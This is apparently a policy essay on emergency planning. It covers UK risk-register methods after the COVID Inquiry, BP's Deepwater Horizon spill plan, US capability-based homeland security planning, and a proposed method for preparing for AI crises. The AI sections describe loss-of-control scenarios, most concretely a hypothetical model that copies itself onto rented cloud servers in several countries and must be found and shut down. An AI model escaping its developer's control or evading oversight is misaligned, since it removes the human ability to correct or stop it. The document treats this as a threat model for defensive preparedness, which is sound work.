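The Inquiry's third recommendation asked the UK and devolved governments to stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios. Hallett wanted them to assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk and to consider how to prevent or limit an emergency as well as deal with its effects. She also wanted them to consider long-term risks, how risks combine, who was most likely to suffer and what the country could actually do in response.

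The government replied in January 2025. It kept the reasonable worst-case scenario and promised to improve the method around it. The UK government (2025) reported in July on what it had done so far. It had set up standing groups of experts to challenge the assumptions behind each assessment, and it planned to begin a review of the method late that year. The review would look at how to give variations and additional scenarios more prominence. Officials had also started work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot of a different approach, which considers the country's ability to respond to a broader range of scenarios. (American homeland security planners had moved in a similar direction years earlier.)

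A year later, the basic method had changed little. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office progress report, still describes one reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. The review under way was considering "multiple risk-scenarios", with changes to follow from 2027, more than seven years after doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cases.

There is a decent argument for keeping a single scenario. Officials can compare a flood with a terrorist attack on one chart only if each has one position on it, and someone buying a stockpile needs one quantity to buy. But the existing method never required departments to stop at one. The 2023 rules allow extra scenarios when a different version of an event would have substantially different effects or need significantly different planning. Officials used this to give coastal, river and surface water flooding separate entries.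 A virus that spreads slowly enough for people to trace it also needs significantly different planning from one that does not, so much of what Hallett asked for was already possible.

The government has done more on pandemics. Officials now plan for all five routes of disease transmission, whereas the old worst case assumed influenza. This approach is sensible because the route largely determines which measures work. Better ventilation, for example, helps against an airborne virus but not against one carried by mosquitoes. In the autumn of 2025 the government also held Exercise PEGASUS, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, and it used the early findings in a new preparedness strategy published in March 2026.

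Other changes concern who takes charge. The Cabinet Office and the responsible departments have written an internal operational plan for each catastrophic risk, with indicative thresholds for when the Cabinet Office should lead the response. These thresholds are looser triggers than the refugee numbers that released money for UNHCR. Hallett had also recommended a single UK-wide strategy for major emergencies, but the government declined to write one, partly because it thought the document would be "unwieldy". It preferred a general framework with a separate plan for each of the worst risks.

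Officials have also started to check whether the country could do what the plans require. In 2026 they assessed 23 response capabilities against the reasonable worst-case scenarios, and for the first time had a dedicated team look for faults in the answers. This is a useful check on overconfidence, but a department can pass the assessment without being able to handle a kind of emergency that the scenarios leave out.

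### AI as a chronic risk

AI first appeared in the National Risk Register in 2023, as Tech Monitor reported. Officials gave it no scenario of its own and listed it with the "chronic" risks. These are continuous problems, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, that gradually wear down the economy, security or people's way of life. "Acute" risks are separate events, such as a fire or a terrorist attack, that need an emergency response. The Cabinet Office acknowledged in 2023 that AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks", but its examples, misinformation and lost competitiveness, were slow-moving.

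The 2026 edition still classifies AI as a chronic risk. Officials assess chronic risks by a separate method and usually respond to them by changing policy, so the register gives no reasonable worst-case scenario for an AI incident, and no likelihood or impact score. A council or hospital that uses the register to decide what to prepare for will not find an AI emergency of any size. Omitting such a scenario was a choice, since the method can be applied to AI. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes researchers doing this in Australia.

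The register deals with AI indirectly. Departments have to show how chronic risks could worsen acute ones, and the government expects AI to make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. The 2026 edition has new entries for cyber attacks on water systems and data infrastructure, and for "digital resilience failure", which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024. This indirect coverage may be enough for many AI incidents. If an attack shuts down a waterworks, people need bottled water and tankers whether or not an AI system wrote the malicious code.

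Planning for consequences alone is not enough when the response depends on the cause. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and was running on rented computers in several countries, someone would have to find the copies, decide whether switching them off could make things worse, and get the companies that own the computers to act. A plan for water shortages or power cuts would cover none of this. The influenza strategy had a similar gap, since it prepared for the sick and the dead but included little on how to stop the disease itself.

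In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which humans lose control of AI. In a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026), the responsible Cabinet Office minister, pointed to the existing treatment of AI as a chronic risk and added that the technology department's own AI risk register did include such scenarios. Another question that day was about how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control. Narayan (2026), in an answer also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, described the technology department's safety research, including a fund of up to £27 million, but did not name a coordinating body. So officials had considered loss of control, but not in the document that emergency planners across the country use.

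By the autumn, ministers were describing AI much more like an acute risk. In October the Cabinet Office, in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), announced work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. It warned that a major incident could develop "quicker and wider" than those governments are set up to handle. The government also said it would explore changes to a cyber security bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight.

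These were only commitments to draw up plans. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that the announcement contained no new power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

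The official definition of an acute risk helps to judge whether the chronic label still holds. In another written answer, *Climate Change*, Jarvis (2025) defined acute risks as discrete events that require an emergency response and are likely to occur over the next two to five years. A serious AI-assisted cyber attack now meets all these conditions. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that the National Cyber Security Centre had advised Britain to be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, the same period officials use for malicious risks. Burnham also cited evidence that AI had assisted an attack that forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline in November. Officials could fairly answer that the register already has entries for cyber attacks.

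Loss of control has no such entry. Its likelihood within five years is much harder to estimate, and the government's AI Security Institute described itself as "highly uncertain" when it warned Burnham that AI might outrun human oversight. But the register already includes events with a chance below 0.2%, so officials could add loss of control without believing it was likely. They would have to believe that it was plausible and called for an emergency response, and the October announcement suggests they believe both.

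The chronic label still suits some of AI's effects, such as those on jobs and on trust in the news. For climate change, the government lists the slow trend as a chronic risk and heatwaves and floods as acute ones. It could do the same for AI, with separate acute entries for the few kinds of incident that would need different responses. Officials would not have to wait for the new method in 2027, because they already update individual risks on a rolling basis.

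## The Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the case for simple plans

British officials set their reasonable worst case by judgement, but American oil companies have to calculate theirs by federal rules. BP's 2009 spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico assumed a blowout about four times as strong as the one that happened there the following year. The plan still failed, which shows that a plan with a high enough worst case can fail for other reasons.

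### The worst-case discharge

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. The act requires the owners of tankers, pipelines and offshore wells to plan for a "worst-case discharge". For an offshore facility, this means the largest foreseeable spill in bad weather. *Navigation and Navigable Waters*, the part of the U.S. Code that contains the planning duty, normally bars a company from handling oil without an approved plan. The plan must name someone with full authority to start the clean-up, and the company must have secured the people and equipment, usually by contract. If a spill happens, the company can't escape liability by showing that it followed the plan.

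The calculation depends on the kind of facility, as eCFR's *Oil-Spill Response Requirements for Facilities Located Seaward of the Coast Line* (2011) explains. For a pipeline, the owner adds the time needed to notice a leak to the time needed to shut the line down, multiplies by the highest flow rate of the past year, and adds the oil that would drain out afterwards. Suppose a company needs two hours to notice a leak and one to close the valves, on a line that carries 1,000 barrels an hour. If another 500 barrels then drain out, it has to plan for 3,500 barrels. (A barrel is about 159 litres.)

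For an exploratory well, the figure is the amount of oil that could escape in a day during an uncontrolled blowout. Engineers estimate it from what they know of the reservoir or of similar ones nearby. The company must describe how it would respond to the blowout for 30 days.

The method doesn't require anyone to decide whether a blowout is credible, so it avoids the trouble that American nuclear regulators had with burst containments. But companies must be able to clean up the worst-case discharge only "to the maximum extent practicable", which the rules define as within the limits of available technology and of the people doing the work. A company can therefore calculate an enormous spill, hire equipment that would recover very little of it, and still comply.

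### Walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

BP's regional plan was nearly 600 pages long. A consulting firm in Houston wrote it, BP's engineers reviewed it, and the Minerals Management Service, the offshore regulator at the time, approved it. After the spill, the Associated Press reported that the plan listed walruses, sea otters and sea lions among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, although none live there. One of the wildlife experts the plan named, Peter Lutz, had died in 2005, four years before its latest revision. At a congressional hearing in June 2010, Representative Edward Markey said that the plans of four other large oil companies were about 90% identical to BP's, and that three of them also mentioned walruses.

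Mistakes like the mention of walruses probably did little harm in themselves, but they suggest that nobody had read the plan closely. That lack of scrutiny matters more for the parts of the plan that looked serious.

BP's regional plan covered all of its facilities in the area, so it was based on the one with the largest possible blowout, an exploratory well that could release 250,000 barrels a day. BP separately estimated that the Macondo well, which the Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling in 2010, could release 162,000 barrels a day. Because this was below 250,000, BP didn't have to change the regional plan. A review for the US Coast Guard, the *Deepwater Horizon ISPR Final Report*, found that neither document explained how BP had arrived at its number.

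On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well blew out, and the explosion killed 11 people. The Coast Guard's reviewers put the initial flow at about 60,000 barrels a day. National Geographic (2011) gives the usual estimate for the whole spill, 4.9 million barrels over 87 days, though a federal judge later put it at 4 million. The planned totals below are the daily figures multiplied by 30.

| | Barrels a day | Days | Total barrels |
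|---|---|---|---|
| BP's regional plan | 250,000 | 30 | 7.5 million |
| BP's estimate for the Macondo well | 162,000 | 30 | 4.9 million |
| The spill | about 60,000 at first | 87 | 4.9 million |

BP's upper limit was therefore high enough for the daily flow and for the total. The spill exceeded it only in length.

The government's plan for the same stretch of coast had a much smaller worst case, in which a loaded tanker hits an offshore structure and spills a million barrels. It also included a blowout of only 10,000 to 20,000 barrels a day. Terry Garcia, a member of the National Commission that investigated the spill for President Obama, told National Geographic that the industry had made tankers safer after Exxon Valdez. But he compared industry and government to an army "always preparing for the last war".

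### What the plan lacked

BP planned to collect most of the oil with skimmers, devices that lift it off the sea surface. According to the plan, the skimmers could recover 491,721 barrels a day, about twice the worst-case discharge. IADC's *BP's Role*, an archived page of the National Commission's findings, notes that that rate was also far above the highest estimates of the actual flow. By 6 July, after more than two months, skimmers had collected a total of 67,143 barrels (Legal Planet, *Another information gap in the Gulf*, 2010), about a seventh of what they were supposed to recover in one day.

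The daily figure came from an official formula, which takes 20% of the amount of liquid that a skimmer can pump in 24 hours, according to its manufacturer. The reduction allows for darkness, waves and thick oil. But oil on the open sea spreads into thin, scattered patches, so a skimmer's crew has to find enough oil before the pump's capacity matters. The Coast Guard's reviewers concluded that the formula was very unreliable. Crews also had to stay out of a five-mile safety zone around the well, where the oil was coming up. Skimming and similar methods removed about 3% of the oil, even with extra equipment from around the world.

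Readers could have spotted this problem from the plan's own figures. The plan listed just under 300,000 barrels of storage, which crews would have filled in about 15 hours at the claimed recovery rate.

The more serious omission was a way to stop the oil at its source. BP's only tested method for stopping a deepwater blowout was to drill a relief well, a second well that meets the first one underground so that engineers can plug it. That takes months, so the 30-day scenario that the rules required made no sense for a well like Macondo. The rules also didn't require any equipment to contain oil on the seabed.

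BP's engineers had to design that equipment while the oil was flowing. The devices they fitted to the well captured about 17% of the oil, more than any other method. Burning removed 5% and chemical dispersants 8%. A new cap stopped the flow on 15 July. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) summarises the Commission staff's verdict that industry and government were completely unprepared for a major catastrophe but responded impressively once it had begun.

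The problem was foreseeable. Soraghan (2010), a reporter for the news service Greenwire, found an environmental assessment for a Shell drilling operation from 2000 that described how hard it could be to regain control of a well in deep water. Like the British influenza planners, BP and its regulator had put most of their effort into coping with the harm and too little into stopping its cause, so a higher worst-case figure would have led them to add more skimmers to the list.

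Regulators have fixed part of this with a separate federal rule that now requires companies drilling in deep water to have access to containment equipment. But in April 2025 the eCFR text still contained both the 20% formula and the 30-day blowout.

### The worst case as a working figure

BP's worst-case figures were useful in one way, because nobody could measure the flow at first and the official estimates were far too low. On 24 April, the Coast Guard and BP announced a flow of up to 1,000 barrels a day. A few days later they raised this to 5,000, which remained the official figure for a month. *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a staff draft from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, traces the 5,000 figure to a one-page note by a government scientist who had watched the oil leave one of two leaks, guessed its speed and called the result very rough. The scientist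 meant the note as a warning that 1,000 was too low.

Coast Guard officers had meanwhile asked for the worst-case discharge and received BP's figure of 162,000 barrels a day. A senior official told the staff that the Coast Guard didn't find that number credible. By 23 April the officers had a revised range of 64,000 to 110,000, and by early May BP had lowered its worst case to 60,000. The responders insisted that they had sized the clean-up to the worst case all along. The staff were still checking this and could not conclude that the low estimates had harmed the clean-up, but they thought the estimates might have hindered the attempts to plug the well.

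BP's original figure was almost three times too high, and the official estimate was about twelve times too low. In the first days of an emergency, a worst case worked out in advance can be a better basis for sending ships than a hurried estimate. The government never told the public which figure it was using, though, and the staff thought that doing so might have improved public confidence.

### Fantasy documents

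The sociologist Lee Clarke had described plans like BP's a decade earlier. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), he examined American plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating people around a nuclear plant on Long Island and recovering from a nuclear war. He called them "fantasy documents". The organisations that wrote them had almost no experience of such events, so they based the plans on smaller events they understood. For example, they treated an enormous spill in rough water as a bigger version of a small spill in a calm harbour. Many of the planners believed in their plans, but Clarke argued that such plans mainly serve to persuade regulators, the public and the organisations themselves that the danger is under control.

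BP's plan fits this description well. The skimmer formula used a pump's performance to predict how skimmers would perform on the open sea, and the regulator accepted it. Clarke's idea is easy to apply after a plan has failed, but a planner needs to recognise a fantasy beforehand. Asking whether anyone had ever done what the plan described, at anything like that scale, would have exposed both the unrealistic skimmer prediction and the lack of a method for stopping the well.

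Other researchers have objected that written plans get too much attention. E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University in 1963, argued from decades of fieldwork that planning is a continuing process and the written plan is only one product of it. People involved in planning also meet the officials they will have to work with, learn what those officials can do, and find out in drills what goes wrong.

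A committee of officials was supposed to meet every year in the New Orleans area to plan for oil spills, but the Coast Guard's reviewers found that it had met only seven times in ten years. They found no sign that local governments had ever attended. Many of the Coast Guard staff they interviewed, including some in senior positions in the response, had never seen BP's plan.

Ronald Perry and Michael Lindell gave more specific reasons to avoid detail in *Preparedness for Emergency Response*, a 2003 article with ten guidelines for planners. They advised planners to concentrate on the principles of a response because nobody can anticipate every contingency, details quickly go out of date, a plan that describes everything makes all tasks look equally important, and a very long plan is hard to use for training. They also thought that responding appropriately matters more than responding fast.

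The first three reasons apply almost exactly to BP's plan. Still, researchers in this field mostly study disasters one at a time, and can't compare a long plan with a short one in the same emergency. Eriksson and McConnell also point out that good plans and good responses don't always go together, so BP's failure is weak evidence that length was the cause. As with the pandemic documents that the COVID-19 Inquiry criticised, a shorter plan with the same gap would have failed too, though readers might have spotted the gap sooner.

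### What Eisenhower meant

People who favour short plans often quote President Eisenhower's remark that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything". He made it in a November 1957 speech to the National Defense Executive Reserve, a group of business executives who had agreed to take government posts in a national emergency. He said he had heard it long before in the army.

Eisenhower introduced the remark with a story about maps. American officers had once trained on maps of Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne, in north-eastern France. Reformers thought it silly to prepare for battles there, and replaced the maps with ones of the country around the army's college in Kansas. Soon afterwards the United States entered the First World War, and its army fought in north-eastern France. Eisenhower said that an emergency is by definition unexpected and will not happen the way people have planned.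 He concluded that the first step is to discard the plans and start again, but that people who haven't been planning can't start intelligently.

This claim is weaker than the slogan suggests. Eisenhower was urging people who would have to run parts of a wartime economy to study the problem closely. He did not recommend vague plans, and the officers in his story would have gained from more detailed knowledge of the right place. His remark also suits an executive who has days to think about reorganising steel production better than it suits a crew on a burning rig, who have far less time.

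### When people need exact instructions

Participants in AI exercises have asked for detailed plans, and for some tasks a detailed plan can save lives. As the 2011 tsunami approached Okawa Elementary School in Ishinomaki, Japan, the staff kept the children in the playground for most of the 50 minutes they had. The school's manual gave their destination as a vacant lot or a park but didn't name one, though that would have taken only one line. The staff discussed where to go, although there was a hill behind the school. The wave killed 74 children and 10 staff. In 2018 a high court held the local authorities liable, partly because the manual had not named a suitable place.

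Surgery offers better evidence, because researchers can test instructions there. In a trial that Alexander Arriaga and colleagues published in 2013, 17 operating-room teams worked through 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrests and massive bleeding. Each team had checklists to follow in a randomly chosen half of its emergencies. The teams were experienced and had trained for this work, but they missed 23% of the essential steps without a checklist, compared with 6% with one. Because the patients were simulated, the trial measured missed steps and not deaths.

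The results for routine operations are more mixed. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) followed about 7,700 patients in eight hospitals around the world, before and after the hospitals adopted a 19-item safety checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, though other changes over the same period could explain part of the fall. When Ontario made such checklists compulsory, David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals. The death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One plausible explanation is that hospitals that volunteer for a trial train their staff properly, while some hospitals under an order only meet the legal requirements, as BP's plan did.

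Even a good checklist can be written for the wrong emergency. In January 2009 a US Airways jet hit a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet over New York and lost thrust in both engines. The crew turned to the checklist for a double engine failure, but it was three pages long and meant for aircraft at cruising height, where pilots would have much more time. They never got past the first part. The captain had switched on the auxiliary power unit well before the list called for it, which kept the aircraft's electrical systems and flight controls working normally. He landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the collision, and all 155 people on board survived. They benefited from training and fixed procedures, and also from the captain's decision to take a step out of order.

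The instructions that worked in these cases were short and specific to a task. An operating-room team can follow a one-page list for a cardiac arrest because someone has already decided what the list can leave out.

### Sorting the decisions before a blowout

A planner can usually decide whether a plan needs a given detail by asking what would happen if people had to work it out during the emergency. Investigators found that the crew of the Deepwater Horizon had been unsure whether the captain or the manager in charge of drilling was in command. Someone had to order the rig to disconnect from the well within minutes. A plan should state who gives that order, who may give it if that person is missing, and which instrument readings require it.

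Equipment that takes months to build also has to be ready before an accident. After the spill, a group of oil companies built a device to cap deepwater wells and equipment to collect up to 60,000 barrels of oil a day, about the flow of the Deepwater Horizon blowout. They later raised the capacity to 100,000. A plan for this equipment can be short, but it needs exact information on where the cap is stored, which ships can carry it and who has agreed to supply them. The companies also have to test the equipment in deep water, because BP's skimmers performed worse during the spill than they had on paper.

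A spill plan should specify which event triggers the drilling of a relief well. BP started its first one on 2 May, 12 days after the explosion. Because drilling takes months, a company should start moving a second rig as soon as it loses control of a well, even though it will have wasted some money if a quicker method works.

Permission is harder to settle in advance, as the argument over dispersants showed. Regional officials had approved these chemicals before the spill, and responders used 1.84 million gallons of them. The Environmental Protection Agency then intervened because of worries about the volume and toxicity, and responders temporarily stopped using them. The Coast Guard's reviewers thought officials should have foreseen those two worries, but might not reasonably have foreseen that anyone would inject dispersant at the wellhead, a mile underwater. So a plan could set the volume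 above which the agency must agree, and a deadline for its answer. Because a plan can't list every technique engineers might invent, it can also name the person who decides whether to try a new one.

Many other choices have to wait until a spill happens. The wind determines each morning where the oil will go, so planners can't decide a year earlier where skimmer crews should work. They can rank marshes and beaches by how much they need protection, and make sure there are enough barriers and trained crews for the first few on the list. BP hired local fishing boats to help without arrangements made in advance. A company could agree on pay, insurance and training beforehand and leave each day's tasks to the people running the response. The engineers at the well needed similar freedom, because their first large containment dome clogged with ice-like crystals of gas and water and they had to try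 something else.

Federal rules already separate some of this material, putting who is in charge and what they do first in the core of an oil company's plan, and the equipment lists, contracts and worst-case scenario in appendices. The company must rehearse the whole plan every three years and submit a revision within 15 days if a contractor's name or capabilities change. The entry for Peter Lutz showed that a contact list is useful only if someone regularly calls the numbers.

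The planners should also have asked what BP would do on day 31. They needed to know how to replace exhausted crews, where to find more storage, and who could take ships and equipment from other coasts that might have a spill of their own. None of this required them to predict how the well would behave.

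## US homeland security: from fifteen scenarios to a list of response capabilities

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials tried to prepare the whole country for disasters without predicting which would happen. They listed what police, firefighters, hospitals and agencies would need to be able to do in any of several very bad disasters.

Planners call this capability-based planning. *Updating the National Planning Scenarios* (Tyszkiewicz, McCleskey and Miller, 2012) defines it as planning under uncertainty to provide capabilities that suit a wide range of future challenges, on a limited budget. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took the method from the Department of Defense, according to *Homeland Security Capabilities-Based Planning*, and began applying it to domestic emergencies in 2004.

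### From 15 scenarios to 36 capabilities

DHS started from 15 National Planning Scenarios written by the President's Homeland Security Council. Twelve were terrorist attacks, including a nuclear bomb, airborne anthrax, plague, nerve gas and a cyber attack. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. Most of the 15 named no particular place, and users could scale the damage to suit their own area.

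*Homeland Security* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes what DHS did next. DHS staff listed every task that someone would have to perform in each scenario, then removed the duplicates with help from state and local responders. That left more than 1,600 tasks, from which they picked about 300 critical ones, such as those that would save lives or prevent serious damage. They grouped these into 36 capabilities. For example, immunising people in the pandemic scenario is part of "mass prophylaxis", which means getting preventive treatment to everyone affected before they fall ill.

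By 2007 the catalogue had grown to nearly 4,800 tasks, but the number of capabilities had risen only to 37. DHS's *Target Capabilities List* (2007) set out measures for each capability, such as notifying people within 15 minutes of an order to take shelter and completing an evacuation within 72 hours if there is advance warning. Groups suggested how much of each capability the country needed, and DHS told them not to be limited by what responders already had. This kept them from assuming a smaller emergency to fit the budget, but it also produced targets that DHS itself called ideals.

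### What the terrorism scenarios distorted

DHS chose so many terrorist attacks to compensate for Americans having much less experience of them than of natural disasters. The council left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, because responders already knew how to deal with them. It also ignored how likely each event was, since nobody could put a sensible probability on most of the attacks.

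This method is reasonable for choosing what to rehearse but riskier for deciding what to buy. GAO's auditors found a real distortion, though a narrower one than might be expected from the count of 12 out of 15. Thirty of the 36 capabilities were useful in any kind of disaster, and DHS estimated that about 80% of the necessary tasks were the same whatever the scenario. One expert told the auditors that the attack on the Pentagon had required familiar routines for a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and a crowd, all at once. Emergency managers call planning around these shared needs "all-hazards" planning, and it relies on the same overlap as the "common consequences" in the British register.

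Of the six capabilities that served only against terrorism, five were for prevention and one was for protecting infrastructure. DHS listed no capability for preventing natural disasters, reasoning that nobody can stop a hurricane, though people can prevent much of the damage. GAO pointed out that many of the infrastructure protection tasks, such as stricter building codes, would also help in an earthquake or a flood, although DHS had linked them only to attacks.

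The distortion was clearer in DHS's grants for first responders. Almost three of every four dollars in the 2005 fiscal year went to programmes aimed at terrorism. The scenarios were not the only cause, because Congress had written that emphasis into law. GAO asked fire, police and other departments whether DHS's training, exercises and grants focused on all hazards, and 31 of the 39 that answered disagreed. GAO hadn't chosen the departments at random, so the figure may not hold for the whole country. Many wanted equipment they could also use in everyday emergencies, and one official worried about equipment "rotting on the shelf".

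Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast less than three weeks after GAO released its report. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) suggested that the responders' complaints might have predicted the government's poor performance. That is possible, but officials hadn't overlooked the threat, since a major hurricane was one of the 15 scenarios. They had described the capabilities they needed but were still years from having them. DHS did not expect to finish its systems for assessing responders and directing money to gaps in their capabilities until 2008.

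The scenarios, which dated from 2003, also aged. In 2012, Tyszkiewicz and colleagues recommended a regular process for updating them and adapting them to the needs of different levels of government.

### The maximum of maximums

After Katrina, FEMA decided that its plans had been too small. In *Maximum of Maximums*, Timothy Manning, then one of FEMA's deputy heads, told Lahey that the plans had worked well for average disasters but failed catastrophically in worse ones. This is evidence against the hope American nuclear planners expressed in 1978 that people could expand a good plan for a moderate emergency to cope with an extreme one.

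FEMA responded with a method called the "maximum of maximums". The agency identified 13 activities that every major disaster requires, such as evacuating and sheltering people. It then modelled several extreme disasters, including a category 5 hurricane in Miami, a magnitude 9 earthquake on the Pacific coast and a nuclear terrorist attack on New York. For each activity, FEMA set the national target at the largest need in any of the disasters. The Miami hurricane could leave 5 million people without shelter, while the next highest figure that Manning mentioned was 1.6 million, so the target for shelter became 5 million. The target for search and rescue could come from a different disaster.

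Together, the targets describe an event that is deliberately overwhelming and worse than any disaster on the list. Fugate (2011), then head of FEMA, told the Senate in his written testimony, *Catastrophic Preparedness*, that worst-case assumptions were meant to strain every level of government and force people to find unconventional solutions. In an article six years later, Fugate (2017) still wanted every government to base its plans on its "worst case credible risk". FEMA had therefore kept the worst credible scenario, but used a separate one for each job responders have to do.

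This fixes one weakness of a single scenario, because planning for a hurricane does very little to prepare responders to treat radiation burns. But the method can only be as good as the scenarios planners choose. If British officials had applied it to their two disease scenarios before 2020, they would have taken the number of hospital beds from the influenza pandemic and the amount of contact tracing from the small outbreak. Their plan would have included a tracing system, but one far too small for COVID-19.

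FEMA did not intend to pay for all of this capacity. A city that might have to rescue 4,000 people but had teams for only 500 could arrange to borrow the rest of the teams from other cities. Officials also cleared private mine-rescue teams to work in places the public teams could not reach in time. FEMA made this kind of planning a condition of its grants, and states and large cities adopted it without any new law.

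Manning thought that planning for all hazards in general had produced plans that mostly listed legal authorities. Planners need some particular disasters in mind to know how many rescuers to train. The number can be rough, since whether a city needs 10 teams or 11 makes little difference to a response on that scale.

Some of the detail was worth writing down in advance. By 2011 FEMA had agreed on 250 "pre-scripted mission assignments" with 29 federal agencies. These are work orders drafted before a disaster for things like heavy-lift helicopters, generators and road-clearing crews. An official can issue one immediately without negotiating its terms, and each can be used in many kinds of disaster.

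Manning saw signs of success in the response to Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but he was describing his own agency's policy and said it was too early for a full assessment. FEMA has continued to measure national needs in this general way, and its *The 2019 National Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA)* (2020) describes the method.

### A library of AI emergencies

In August 2026, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues proposed doing the same for AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, a paper from a research programme run by Arcadia Impact. They object to "predict-then-act" planning, in which officials score each risk for likelihood and harm, as the British do, and then prepare for the highest-scoring ones. Experts disagree too widely about AI for anyone to trust such scores.

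Researchers call this situation deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree on the probabilities of outcomes or on how to model them. In the field of decision-making under deep uncertainty, planners test a proposed action in a large number of plausible futures and look for the ones in which it fails. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes this as asking which actions work across many futures instead of what will happen.

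In the new paper, Mengesha and colleagues start with four classes of emergency. To avoid choosing scenarios by instinct, they ask three yes-or-no questions in each class and look for a scenario that fits each combination of answers. Other work, such as *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), covers one of the four classes in more depth.

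| Class | First question | Second question | Third question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is access to the AI concentrated in a few hands? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the user authorised to use the AI this way? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the user authorised to use the AI this way? | Is access to the AI concentrated in a few hands? |
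| AI and cyber attacks | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is access to the AI concentrated in a few hands? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, so a complete library would have 32 scenarios. The researchers had 28 in their main count. This procedure would have helped the American planners of 2003, who could not have made 12 of their 15 scenarios terrorist attacks if they had been required to cover every combination in which nobody intends the outcome. But the procedure only protects against biases that its questions cover. For example, no question covers whether the emergency lasts a day or a year, so every scenario could be a short one.

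The researchers then define a response capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a model or restoring infrastructure. They arrive at 65 of these. Raters consider each one in each scenario and answer five questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government use it in time without having prepared?
- Would the response fail without it, because nothing could replace it?
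- How effective would it be (negligible, partial or major)?
- How much harm would using it cause (low, significant or severe)?

Raters answer the first three questions yes or no, because a small group can rank capabilities roughly more reliably than it can score each one precisely.

### Shutting down an escaped model

Suppose that on Monday an unreleased AI model copies itself onto servers it has rented from a cloud company. Its developer notices on Tuesday and calls the government. By Friday, a dozen cloud companies in several countries are hosting copies. The capability considered here is containment of computing power, which in this case means making a cloud company shut down the servers.

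Raters first have to decide when the government would use the shutdown. The need exists on Monday, but nobody knows about it. On Tuesday the government knows, would want to act, and could reach the right servers with an order, so the raters judge the shutdown as if it happened then. They might rate its effectiveness as major, since it could end the emergency, and its harm as significant, because other customers would lose their service. They might also decide that nothing else could stop the copies.

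The question about preparation uses a later time. Acting early works better, but a government that has not prepared needs a few days to get organised. Raters therefore look for the last moment before the shutdown would become less effective or more harmful, which in this case is Thursday. If officials could not find a legal power, draft an order and reach the right person at the cloud company by then, they need to prepare these steps beforehand.

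The researchers then offer five decision rules, each suited to a government with different priorities. The last column applies them to the shutdown.

| Rule | A capability passes if | The shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | it is at least partly effective and the harm is not severe | passes |
| Decisive-only | its effect is major and the harm is not severe | passes |
| Do-no-harm | it is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort | fails |
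| Load-bearing | it is at least partly effective and nothing can replace it | passes |
| Worst-case | it meets the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens human existence | passes only if raters think this scenario does |

A capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes. The method's main attraction is that nobody had to estimate the chance that a model would escape. But none of the rules accounts for whether a government could improvise the capability. Officials would have to consider that alongside the scores, because a useful capability is much less urgent to buy if they can improvise it.

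### What the pilot found

The researchers ran out of time after rating 13 of the 65 capabilities. They did the rating themselves, with at most two people on each capability, and describe the results as illustrations of the method. Rating every capability for 28 scenarios would involve 1,820 combinations, and a single rater would have to answer up to five questions for each.

Two kinds of coordination ranked highest under nearly every rule: getting a government's own institutions to act, and joint action with other countries. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which getting a government's own institutions to act passed in only 4% of scenarios, or about one scenario in the library. Containing an AI system that is already in use did best under that rule, at 32%, or about nine scenarios. This is believable because officials have to talk to each other in almost any emergency, but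 talking is rarely enough to end it.

For 12 of the 13 capabilities, the raters mostly thought a government could not improvise them in time. The gap between what was needed and what officials could improvise was largest for loss of control, at 62%, and smallest for cyber attacks, at 36%. Governments already have hospitals, public health agencies and cyber security teams, but no comparable organisation for finding an escaped AI model.

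In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, and the researchers conclude that a government with only some of them might effectively have nothing. If they are right, these capabilities differ seriously from FEMA's shelters, where a country that meets half its target still houses 2.5 million people. A ranked list would also be a poor guide to what to buy, because a government with the top five capabilities could still be unable to stop an escaped model without the other seven. But the finding depends on one or two people's judgement that no substitute existed, and people in a real emergency often find partial substitutes.

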